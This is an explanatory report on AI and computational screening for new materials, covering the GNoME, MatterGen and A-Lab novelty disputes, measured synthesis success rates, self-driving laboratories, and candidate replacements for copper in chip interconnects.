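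A model with good average accuracy can still screen candidates poorly. Riebesell (2025) points out that formation energy, which these models usually predict, does not directly show whether a crystal is stable. Stability depends on small differences between large energies. In the invented example, A₃B was only 0.02 eV per atom below the old hull, so an error of that size could have changed the result. Stable crystals are also rare among the candidates. Suppose 10,000 out of a million are stable, and a model correctly passes 95% of them but wrongly passes 5% of the others. It would pass 9,500 stable crystals and 49,500 unstable ones, so only 16% of the crystals it passed would be stable.

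Potentials are also less reliable in conditions unlike their training data. Merchant and colleagues trained one potential on a material at 400 kelvin (K) and tested it at 1,000 K, where atoms move much further from their usual places. It did worse than a potential first trained on GNoME's varied data. Broad training data help, and the GNoME potential even worked on melted structures that were not in its training data.

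However, more data of the same kind cannot correct the errors in DFT itself, because a potential that copied DFT calculations perfectly would copy their errors too. For example, the result of a DFT calculation can depend on how the magnetic directions of the atoms line up, but Merchant and colleagues tried only one starting pattern per crystal because trying more would have taken too much computation. Li and colleagues also warn that standard DFT is inadequate for materials whose electrons interact strongly, including the copper-based superconductors.

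### An AI agent searches for superconductors

Once a model can rate millions of crystals, researchers have to choose which ones to test in the laboratory. Li and colleagues built an AI agent, ElementsClaw, to help with this. It combines Elements with a language model and can search the literature, run predictions and train new tools. They used it to look for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance below a critical temperature.

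The agent started with about 72,000 known structures and kept the 1,524 with a predicted critical temperature above 4 K. It then searched published papers for each one. After people checked the results, the list contained 158 confirmed superconductors, 385 materials that do not superconduct and 981 open cases. Of the 158, 66 were missing from a standard database. The agent used the confirmed cases to train a classifier, and the researchers eventually applied its tools to 2.4 million crystals. This produced 68,000 candidates in 28 GPU-hours, or about 24 crystals per second on each GPU. The search was this fast partly because it used existing collections of relaxed structures.

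Li and colleagues highlight four new superconductors they made, with critical temperatures between 2.5 and 6.5 K. Only one, Zr₃ScRe₈, came from the search of 2.4 million. The model had predicted a critical temperature above 9 K for it, but the measured value was 6.5 K. All four contain a lot of rhenium and belong to families close to known superconductors, and the literature search had already found several older materials with critical temperatures above 10 K. The experiments show that the agent can find real superconductors, but they give little idea of how many of the 68,000 candidates would work.

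The other tests included HfZrRe, which the agent had rejected because it was more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. In the laboratory, it separated into different phases. For Zr₄VRe₇, already in GNoME's database, Elements predicted a different crystal structure with lower energy, and the experiment confirmed it. Zr₂VRe₃, which had a high predicted critical temperature, formed as planned but did not superconduct in bulk. Li and colleagues attribute this to the magnetism of vanadium atoms, which their DFT training data did not capture.

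### Why stability at absolute zero is a weak test

The hull compares energies at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic crystals in hot furnaces. At those temperatures, stability depends on free energy, which is the energy minus temperature times entropy. Entropy measures how many arrangements of the atoms are possible, so a disordered crystal becomes more stable relative to ordered ones as the temperature rises.

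TbSmSeO₂, a GNoME crystal with equal numbers of terbium and samarium atoms, shows how much random mixing of elements can matter. GNoME's version puts each of the two elements on its own set of sites, but in a real crystal they would probably mix at random, because they have the same charge here and are nearly the same size. This mixing adds entropy of *k* ln 2 per site, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At 1,000 K that lowers the free energy by about 0.06 eV per mixed site. Two atoms in five are on such sites, so the reduction is about 0.024 eV per atom, more than twice the average error of GNoME's final models. The ordered crystal would be more stable at 1,000 K only if its energy were at least that much lower than the mixed crystal's.

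Atomic vibrations change with temperature and can favour a different structure. Merchant and colleagues list vibrations, disorder and competing structures among the problems GNoME leaves unsolved, along with synthesizability (whether an available method can make the material).

Screening by the hull can also reject useful materials. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. Hafnium oxide is an example closer to chips. Its ferroelectric form, which keeps an electrical polarisation that a voltage can reverse, is typically about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form, according to *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026). A strict search for crystals on the hull would exclude the ferroelectric form. This is a good reason for the looser limit of 0.1 eV per atom,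 although that limit also lets in many crystals that nobody will ever make.

Surfaces matter more in a chip than in a lump of material. In a film eight atomic layers thick, a quarter of the atoms are in the top or bottom layer, where they have different neighbours from the atoms inside. The standard calculation assumes a perfect, infinite crystal, so it has no surfaces. It also leaves out defects such as missing atoms and impurities, even though tiny amounts of these can control how a semiconductor conducts. Researchers can calculate all these effects, but doing so for hundreds of thousands of candidates would use up much of the time that screening saves.

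### The dispute over novelty and usefulness

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's results and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They looked through 250 entries in one GNoME collection, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870. They could match all ten to structures already in the ICSD, usually with similar elements in place of the original ones. Many entries, including TbSmSeO₂, appeared new because near-identical elements were assigned to separate sites. Nearly 42,000 entries, about 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, and Cheetham and Seshadri doubt that the rarest of these compounds could ever be useful.

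A sample of ten is too small to settle how many new structures the list contains. Merchant and colleagues counted 45,500 new structure types, which would make up at least 12% of the stable crystals. If the share were exactly 12%, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 28% of the time. Artificial order is a more serious problem because it affects how the software counts new structures. Cheetham and Seshadri did think the overall compositions were credible and the underlying approach was sound.

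DeepMind replied, "We stand by all claims", in a statement to 404 Media for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. It added that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. That is a fair defence of the method, since a known structure with new elements can have new properties, but it does not address the objection about disorder. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, a news article published two years after the GNoME paper, reports calls for the paper to be retracted over duplicates.

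MatterGen's developers tried to avoid this problem. Their novelty check included 117,652 disordered structures and a method for matching ordered crystals to disordered ones. To demonstrate the model, they generated 8,192 candidates for each of four bulk modulus targets and filtered them down to 75. They tried to make four of these and succeeded with one, which they reported as a disordered version of a new compound, TaCr₂O₆.

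Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that MatterGen's tantalum-chromium oxide was not a new material. Chemists had described a tantalum-chromium oxide with the same structure in 1971, and that compound was in the reference data for MatterGen's novelty check. The training data also contained ordered versions of it. The 1971 compound has equal amounts of the two metals, while MatterGen's has one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms. But tantalum and chromium can share sites in this structure over a wide range of proportions, so Juelsholt regards MatterGen's compound as another composition in a known series.

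Juelsholt also reanalysed the published X-ray data. The original analysis treated the atoms as perfectly still, which is physically impossible. This distorted the estimated proportions. Allowing for realistic motion gave a metal content of 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, closer to the old compound than to the prediction. The old compound is stiffer, with a bulk modulus of 181 GPa compared with the 169 GPa that Zeni and colleagues estimated for their sample.

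Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. In their original paper, they had acknowledged that the sample was disordered and called experiments "the ultimate test", but they had not identified the older compound. The reanalysis makes a strong case against the showcase material, but it does not show that MatterGen mostly repeats old compounds. Apart from some disordered iron oxides, Juelsholt could not match any of MatterGen's other published predictions to known compounds. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) suggests that some MatterGen crystals fall between copies and new structures. Among those that matched no training structure, one was a training crystal with a nickel atom removed, and another was two training crystals stacked together.

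Researchers disagree about how useful the new crystals are. Merchant and colleagues report that GNoME increased the number of stable layered materials from about 1,000 to 52,000 and found 528 promising lithium conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that the proposed conductors contain elements that tend to break down in a battery. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, told 404 Media that scientists know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals already on record, so predicting properties might help more than adding crystals.

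Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, said at a 2026 forum that he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery in the past five or six years. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (Zhan, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI will replace materials scientists, includes his remark and another expert's estimate that a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into use. On that timescale, even an excellent crystal from GNoME's 2023 list would probably not be in a product yet.

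## Making the predicted materials in the laboratory

A predicted crystal is a set of atomic positions. It doesn't specify which starting materials to use, how hot to heat them, for how long, in what gas or in what container. For most of the oxides and phosphates on these lists, chemists mix powders, known as precursors, and heat them until atoms move between the grains and a new crystal grows. That crystal may not be the predicted one, even if the prediction of its stability is correct.

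### Why a stable crystal may not form

Powders react where their grains touch, usually two substances at a time, so the mixture often passes through intermediate compounds. If these are almost as stable as the target, little energy remains to drive the last step, and the reaction can stall. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, report this problem with the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. One set of precursors first formed two simpler phosphates, which could release only 0.008 eV per atom by combining into the target. A different set formed another intermediate, which left 0.077 eV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

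Ammonium phosphate, a common precursor, evaporates above 450 °C unless another ingredient captures its phosphate first. Some mixtures melt and cool into a glass, which has no crystal structure. The furnace gas can also add oxygen to the product or remove oxygen from it.

Chemists can calculate some synthesis conditions in advance. *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (2026) describes a fast way to calculate the conditions under which a predicted compound is stable. The paper applies the method to 48 families of metal phosphosulfides, with more than 1,000 three-element compounds, and reports promising agreement with the conditions chemists already use. Such a calculation narrows the choice of temperature and atmosphere, but it does not show how fast the reaction will go or which intermediates will interfere.

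### How X-rays identify the product

To find out what came out of the furnace, chemists usually grind it up and measure how the powder scatters X-rays, a method called X-ray diffraction. A crystal contains many parallel planes of atoms. X-rays reflecting from neighbouring planes reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between planes, θ is the angle between the beam and the planes, and *n* is a whole number. The detector records a peak at each of these angles. The positions of the peaks give the distances between planes, and their heights depend on which atoms are where.

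Software then analyses the measured pattern using Rietveld refinement. It calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture of crystals would produce, then adjusts the proportions of the crystals and the positions of their atoms until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit does not prove that the proposed mixture is correct, because different structures can produce the same pattern.

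The method has particular trouble with disorder, which underlies many objections to GNoME and MatterGen. X-rays scatter from electrons, and neighbouring elements such as iron and cobalt differ by only one electron, so a crystal in which they occupy separate sites looks almost the same as one in which they share sites at random.

### The A-Lab dispute

Szymanski and colleagues built A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, to make predicted crystals faster. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The researchers picked targets that were on the hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it and that would not react with air. A model trained on published syntheses looked for similar known compounds and proposed up to five recipes for each target, and another model suggested the temperature. Robot arms weighed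 and mixed the powders, loaded them into furnaces, ground the products and measured them with X-rays. If the target made up no more than half the sample, a planning program chose new precursors, using calculated energies and the reactions A-Lab had already observed.

The original 2023 paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets after 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They looked at 43 compounds, including two that had needed human help. For 36 of these, the original paper had claimed that the target made up most of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36:

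| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The researchers fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the elements occupy separate sites, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how they reached these judgements. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate sites, so successive planes of atoms differ and produce an extra peak at about 21° on the detector's scale. If the metals mix at random, the planes are alike on average and their reflections cancel at that angle. A-Lab's sample did not show the peak. Its repeat length was 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 4.214 for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide. This is about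 a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

Another five compounds belong to the same family as the pigment Naples yellow, and chemists reported disordered versions of them in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. But they only needed to show that known materials could explain the data, because a claim of discovery has to rule that out.

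A correction followed in 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explained that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the 40 remaining successes, they confirmed 36 and found X-ray evidence alone inconclusive for four. The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

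Reviewers checked the new analysis, but it does not settle the dispute about disorder. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different material, often one that was already known. The 36 successes therefore show that A-Lab can make compounds with roughly the intended structure, but not that the ordered crystals in the database exist. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026) still repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

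The robotics results withstood scrutiny better than the claims that the materials were new. A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced the intended material. The planning program improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all.

Of the 17 targets that A-Lab could not make, 11 reacted too slowly, one lost an ingredient to evaporation and one melted into a glass. For three more, the calculated stability was probably wrong, and the last was not stable even according to the calculation. The researchers later made two of the slow ones by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Better equipment could fix many of these failures, but it would not help with a crystal that is unstable.

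Even at this speed, one A-Lab would need about 300 years to try all 381,000 crystals on GNoME's hull. Nobody needs to make them all, but a lab can try only a small fraction of them, so choosing the right ones matters a lot.

### How often predictions succeed

A very low success rate sometimes appears in the literature. In *Beyond Structure*, Lambard (2026) writes that chemists have made fewer than 2% of more than 50,000 predicted low-energy phases, citing a 2019 commentary in *Nature* by the physicist Alex Zunger. The figure therefore predates GNoME, and the phases not yet made include those that nobody had tried to make as well as those that failed. It cannot support Lambard's conclusion that fewer than 2% of predicted phases "are ever realised". Experiments that start with a list of predictions and report every failure are a better guide to the success rate.

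Zunger helped run the most successful of these. In *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds*, Gautier, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied a single family of compounds, which contain three elements in equal amounts and have 18 outer electrons per formula unit. They tried to make 16 predicted compounds, and 15 formed with the predicted structure.

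Other groups did much worse. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, cite a test on sulfides and selenides in which none of 15 candidates formed. They also tested 34 three-element compounds themselves, taken from three large databases and all on or close to a hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap, then held some samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

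Eight of the 34 compounds formed ordered structures, though two of these differed from the most stable structure in the databases. Three of the eight were already in the literature. Di Gianluca and colleagues found three materials, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, that were new by the strictest standard, which requires an ordered crystal at a composition nobody had reported in any form. Ten other targets formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, although X-rays could not rule out the ordered version for three of them. One target formed a different disordered mixture, 11 separated into several materials, and four gave patterns that the researchers could not fully explain.

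Arc melting may have caused some of the failures, because the samples cool quickly, which can freeze disorder in place before the atoms become ordered. But two alloys still lacked the predicted order after a week at 1,000 °C, so fast cooling cannot explain every failure.

The databases also often disagree with each other. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

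A better choice of targets would have avoided most of the failures. An existing model uses the chemical formula alone to estimate a material's disorder probability, the chance that its elements share sites. None of the 14 targets with a disorder probability above 50% formed as predicted. Di Gianluca and colleagues also used a machine-learned potential to check whether the atoms would return to their places after a small push. Eleven targets passed this check, had a disorder probability below 20% and were below the hull in one of the databases. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. The filters fit these results well, but they need a test on new targets because the researchers chose this combination after seeing the outcomes.

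A compound's distance below the hull also seems to matter. In the 2015 experiment, the six purest products were all at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in 2026. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between stability and success at A-Lab, but nearly all their targets were stable, and they counted disordered products as successes.

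Another approach is to train a model on what chemists have and have not made. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, trained one on about 49,000 compositions with an experimental record and 129,000 without. When it labelled a test compound as makeable, a record existed 76% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple rule that accepts any compound close to the hull. Both figures may be too low, because some compounds without a record could still be made.

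Prein and colleagues applied the model to 4.4 million predicted crystals. They kept the highest-scoring ones and removed non-oxides, toxic compounds and those containing expensive platinum-group metals, which left about 500. A language model then searched the web for earlier syntheses, and an expert removed unrealistic or well-explored candidates. From the rest, the team chose 24 with compatible recipes, so that 12 could share a furnace at a time.

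The experiments covered 24 samples and took only three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles so firmly that nobody could analyse them, and seven of the other 16 contained the target. The usual summary of "7 out of 16" leaves out the stuck samples. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 44% to 29%.

Few of the products were new. Nd₃BTeO₉, a GNoME prediction, came out almost pure, but another group had already reported making it, though it hadn't published the full structure. Y₂MnFeO₆ formed with the intended structure but made up just 3.3% of its sample. The model had learned to pick makeable compounds partly by favoring close relatives of known ones.

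| Experiment | Predictions tried | Target found in the product | New ordered compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36, including disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 24 | 7 | At most 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

These rates come from different kinds of chemistry and use different definitions of success, so averaging them would make little sense. They do suggest that chemists can often make a predicted material if it is chosen carefully, but are unlikely to succeed with one picked at random from a large database.

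### Recipes from people and language models

If recipes are the obstacle, a language model trained on the chemical literature might help. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's recipes with a chemist's. The team chose a well-studied family of layered oxides with 12 known members and nine that nobody had reported. For each material, Bassen wrote a recipe and asked the model for another. The team carried out every recipe twice and checked the products with X-rays. If both recipes failed, Bassen and the model used the results to write new ones.

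| Share of successful trials | Human recipes | Language-model recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Known compounds, first round | 83% | 75% |
| Unreported compounds, first round | 17% | 22% |
| Known compounds, after feedback | 79% | 71% |
| Unreported compounds, after feedback | 22% | 14% |

The differences are small. In the first round, the human recipes worked for 10 of the 12 known compounds and the model's for 9. The extra failure was LaNiO₃, which needs strongly oxidising conditions. Bassen used a recently developed molten-salt method, while the model suggested simply heating the powders. For the unreported compounds, the difference in the first round was a single trial out of 18. The low success rates for these compounds also overstate the progress, because any sign of a new material counted as a success, whether or not it was the target.

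The overall rates for known compounds fell after feedback because the second round consisted largely of difficult cases. With feedback, both Bassen and the model found a working recipe for one of these, La₄Ni₃O₁₀, on the second attempt. The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can write a usable recipe for a familiar type of oxide, but with only one chemist and one chemical family, it cannot show how language models compare with chemists in general.

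The most interesting product, Ba₃PtO₅, formed by accident when barium carbonate reacted with the platinum crucible during an attempt to grow crystals of Ba₂TbO₄. It has a new type of structure, and neither recipe was meant to produce it. Two trials of the same human recipe also gave different results. The researchers could not tell why, but they suspect small differences in the furnace, the humidity or the ingredients. Published recipes rarely record such details, so a model cannot learn them from the literature.

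Language models can also suggest starting conditions for experiments that are then refined round by round. In *Synthesizing like a chemist*, Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) tried this with thin films, which are closer to what a chip factory needs than powders are. They aimed to make Rb₃BiI₆, for which they found no earlier experimental report. A language model read related papers and suggested ranges and starting values for five settings, such as the spinning speed that spreads the liquid and the heating temperature. An optimisation program then used the results of each round to choose the next settings. A camera that records a full spectrum for every pixel let the team score each film within ten minutes.

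In the first round, nine of the 36 films made with the language model's settings were among the best trade-offs between coverage, evenness and estimated purity, compared with three of the 36 made from evenly spread starting points. The language model's lead lasted through three more rounds. But the model had also chosen a narrower range to search, and the team ran each version of the whole process only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

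### What self-driving laboratories do now

Most self-driving laboratories improve a known material or process instead of looking for new compounds. Brown and colleagues describe several:

| Laboratory | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ARES | Growing carbon nanotubes | More than 600 experiments in one series; growth up to eight times faster in later work |
| Mobile robotic chemist | Improving catalysts that make hydrogen with light | 688 experiments in eight days; catalysts six times as active as the first mixtures |
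| AMANDA | Making and testing organic solar cells | An estimated 216 devices per working day |
| AdaCarbon | Making and testing electrodes for converting carbon dioxide | Three times as fast as manual work |

Argonne National Laboratory's Polybot, which mixes, coats and tests films of polymers that conduct electricity, is closer to electronics. Such work suits automation because the robot can measure the property being improved, such as conductivity, and no one has to prove that the material is new. Chip manufacturing also involves a lot of process tuning, so automating this kind of work may be more useful for hardware than a long list of new crystals.

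The speed of a self-driving laboratory depends on its slowest step. Suppose making a sample and analysing it each take a day. A robot that makes samples ten times as fast cuts the total from 2 days to 1.1, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Lambard expects analysis to be the slowest step in many projects. Powders are also harder for robots to handle than liquids. According to Lambard, it is still difficult to reliably automate grinding, weighing, pressing pellets, loading hot furnaces and controlling the gas inside them.

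People still choose the research problem, repair the equipment, maintain its software and judge the difficult results. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a laboratory can increase its output without improving the evidence for its claims. At A-Lab, for example, robots ran the experiments and software learned from the results, but the X-ray data could not support the claim of 41 new materials.

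AI may gradually take over more of this analysis. Di Gianluca and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to run X-ray refinements and search the literature for earlier reports of their compounds. The researchers directed each task, checked the output and made the final decisions.

### The disavowed productivity study

Forecasters want to know how much all this raises the output of a real research department. In November 2024, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to provide an answer. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly timed stages. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Forecasters relied on it because it appeared to measure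 AI's effect on working scientists, not just its performance on a benchmark.

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. Forecasts can no longer rely on the paper's 44% figure. Results from robot campaigns cannot replace that figure, because the number of experiments per day does not measure how many useful materials a company gains.

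## What AI screening has delivered for chips and optical components

Computer searches have suggested many materials for chips. Researchers have made a few of them into laboratory samples, thin films (the form a material usually takes in a chip) or experimental devices, but most still exist only in calculations.

Many of these searches did not use AI either. In high-throughput DFT, software runs the same quantum-mechanical calculation on hundreds or thousands of crystals, and researchers keep those that pass fixed limits. This process involves no machine learning, so its successes are not evidence that AI can speed up its own hardware.

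| Material | What led to it | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 61 ruthenium compounds for wires | Plain DFT | Calculated; chemists had already made 14 |
| 13 cobalt compounds for wires | Plain DFT | Calculated; researchers had already measured one as a thin film |
| Titanium sulfide, zirconium diboride and three nitrides for wires | Physics simulations, with a minor role for machine learning | Calculated as wires |
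| Niobium phosphide for wires | Physics and laboratory work | Measured as very thin ribbons |
| Over 500 insulators that conduct heat | Language-model agents | Calculated |
| Two ceramics for capacitors | Machine learning | Made and measured |
| Ge₄Sb₆Te₇ for optical switches and memory | Machine learning that chose the measurements | Built into experimental devices |

### Why copper gets worse in narrow wires

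An electron in bulk copper travels about 39 nanometres on average, its mean free path, before something deflects it. The narrowest interconnects in leading chips are only about 15 nanometres wide, according to *反常的“拓扑”导线* (Li Huiyu, 2026), a Chinese news report on new wire materials. Most electrons in such a wire hit a surface or a boundary between crystal grains long before they have gone 39 nanometres, and these extra collisions raise the resistivity. At a width of 10 nanometres, copper's resistivity is about ten times its normal value (Maeng and Lee, 2026, *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials*). Resistance rises even faster as the wire narrows, because its cross-section shrinks too. Li Huiyu writes that this resistance can delay a signal by up to 20 times a transistor's switching time.

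Copper wires also need a barrier layer, which stops copper atoms from spreading into the insulator, and a liner, which helps the copper stick. Manufacturers cannot thin these layers in proportion to the wire. If these layers took up 2 nanometres on each side, a 15-nanometre wire would have 11 nanometres of copper across its width, and a 10-nanometre wire would have only 6.

A rough formula for the resistivity ρ of a narrow wire is:

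ρ ≈ ρ₀ + k · ρ₀λ/d

Here ρ₀ is the metal's normal resistivity, λ is the mean free path, *d* is the width, and *k* depends on how strongly surfaces and grain boundaries scatter electrons. As *d* shrinks, the second term becomes larger than the first, so the product ρ₀λ matters more than ρ₀ alone. For copper, the product is about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ ohm-metres squared. Dividing it by a width of 10 nanometres gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres, about four times copper's normal resistivity of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

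A poor conductor with a short mean free path can therefore conduct better than copper, but only in a narrow enough wire. Suppose a metal has a normal resistivity of 5 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres and a mean free path of 8 nanometres, so that its ρ₀λ is 40% lower than copper's. With *k* = 1, the metal is slightly worse than copper at 10 nanometres and better below about 8 nanometres. A low ρ₀λ is a good reason to test a metal, but it does not show that the metal would improve today's wires.

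Searches for a replacement usually add a second measure, cohesive energy, which is the energy needed to separate a crystal into single atoms. The current in a narrow wire gradually pushes atoms along until gaps open, a problem called electromigration. Strongly bound atoms resist this better and are less likely to move into the insulator, so the wire might work with a thinner barrier or none.

### Candidate metals from plain DFT

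Electrons in ruthenium have a mean free path of only 6.7 nanometres, and chipmakers' researchers have already tried making wires from it. Maeng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects*, searched for a better wire material among ruthenium's compounds. They took 2,106 compounds from the Materials Project and kept the 805 that were metallic, were no more than 0.02 eV per atom above the hull, and had at most 20 atoms per unit cell. They then calculated ρ₀λ and looked up the cohesive energy for each, and 61 passed.

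A compound could be up to 20% worse than copper on either measure and still pass, because a slightly worse conductor might stick better to the insulator or be better suited to the factory. Twenty-three of the 61 compounds contain two elements, and 17 of those have a lower ρ₀λ than copper. Four of the 23 contain technetium or uranium, which are radioactive and would be very hard to bring into a chip factory. No four-element compound passed, partly because the 20-atom limit removed about half of them before anyone calculated their conductivity.

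Chemists had already made 14 of the 61 candidates. The other 47 face the problems that A-Lab and similar experiments ran into, including random mixing of similar metals, which is especially bad for wires. Several candidates pair ruthenium with a metal it could easily mix with, such as osmium or iridium. Maeng and Lee, who used the same method on cobalt compounds, explain that random mixing scatters electrons and raises the resistivity. The resistivity calculated for an ordered crystal is therefore a best case.

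Maeng and Lee started with 551 cobalt compounds, of which 143 passed the first filters and 13 made the final list. By their count, only six of the 13 strictly beat copper. Most of the 13 are magnetic, which could disturb signals in neighbouring wires. Chemists had already made five of the 13, including cobalt platinum (CoPt), and other researchers had measured a lower resistivity than copper's in CoPt films up to 10 nanometres thick. The search thus picked out a material already known to conduct well, which gives some support for the method.

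Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the chip industry, carried out a similar search. In *Exploring binary intermetallics for advanced interconnect applications using ab initio simulations*, Sankaran, Moors and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 270 alloys based on copper, aluminium, ruthenium or molybdenum and found 41 that beat copper on both measures. They then checked the literature, because normal resistivity is very hard to calculate and few of the alloys had good electrical measurements. They favoured NiAl, AlRu and AlCu₃, which other groups had already studied in the laboratory.

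AlRu is on both the imec list and the ruthenium list. Sankaran and colleagues put its ρ₀λ at 38% below copper's, while Maeng, Lim and colleagues put it at 16% below, although both groups used the same DFT functional. Because estimates can differ this much, the order of the candidates within a list means little.

Machine learning was not used to choose any of these candidates. It could speed up the calculations, but lists short enough to test in a laboratory already exist. Sankaran and colleagues found that measurements are missing, especially for films around 10 nanometres thick or thinner.

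### Wires that conduct along their surfaces

Some crystals could get around the surface problem. In a topological conductor, the crystal's electronic structure guarantees that electrons can flow along the surface, and roughness there deflects them much less than in copper. Thinning such a wire gives it more surface relative to its volume, so its resistivity can fall.

Tyner, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects*, a study with IBM, simulated this for many crystals. They calculated how easily electrons pass through a wire of width *W* and fitted the results to a straight line:

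T = T_S + W · g

W · g is the flow through the interior, which shrinks as the wire gets narrower, and T_S is the flow along the surface, which stays the same. The researchers found T_S by calculating the flow at several widths and extending the line to zero width. From about 3,000 such results, covering different crystals, surfaces, directions and electron energies, they picked out titanium sulfide (TiS), zirconium diboride (ZrB₂) and the nitrides of molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten. In the simulations, these conducted at least as well as copper and the best-known topological candidates.

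They also tested how damage affects the surface flow by removing surface cells at random. Raising the share of missing cells from 1% to 5% cut the flow by 48% in TiS, 65% in ZrB₂ and 75% in molybdenum nitride. All the simulations were for absolute zero, where atomic vibrations do not scatter electrons. The researchers expect the ranking to hold at room temperature, but a real chip would be a much harder test. They knew of no report of TiS being made in the structure they simulated. ZrB₂ is a safer candidate because earlier experiments found low resistivity in its thin films.

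AI played a small part in this study. Tyner and colleagues chose the crystals largely by searching databases and papers by hand, and used physics calculations to determine the surface flow. A machine-learned potential estimated the energy of each surface, one of the three quantities in the final ranking. After the search, the researchers trained a simple model, a random forest, to predict surface flow from a compound's elements and crystal symmetry. They used it only to show that such predictions are feasible, but they suggest applying it to large collections such as GNoME's, which could eventually be a real AI search for wire materials.

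Laboratory work has moved faster. On 25 November 2026, a team led by the Stanford physicist Eric Pop reported making ribbons of niobium phosphide (NbP) less than 10 nanometres wide and 1.5 nanometres thick. According to Li Huiyu, the ribbons have lower resistivity than copper of the same cross-section and can be made with existing chip-making processes. *Semimetal nanoribbons become better electrical conductors as they get thinner* (Wogan, 2026) also describes them as a possible replacement for copper. Judy Cha, a materials physicist at Cornell University, called making the ribbons an extremely important advance.

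But Cha and others doubt the explanation. The ribbons carry a layer of niobium, and data in the paper indicate that without it the resistivity would not fall as the ribbons shrink. Ching-Tzu Chen of IBM, who also worked on Tyner and colleagues' study, told Li Huiyu that the assumption about this layer is key to explaining the drop. Reviewers of the paper also said that topological conduction is hard to reconcile with an amorphous material, which lacks a regular crystal structure.

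A chipmaker can use a wire that conducts well without knowing why it does, but the explanation matters a great deal for computer searches. If the niobium layer is responsible, a program that ranks perfect crystals by their topological surface flow uses the wrong criterion, and a model trained on that ranking would repeat the error.

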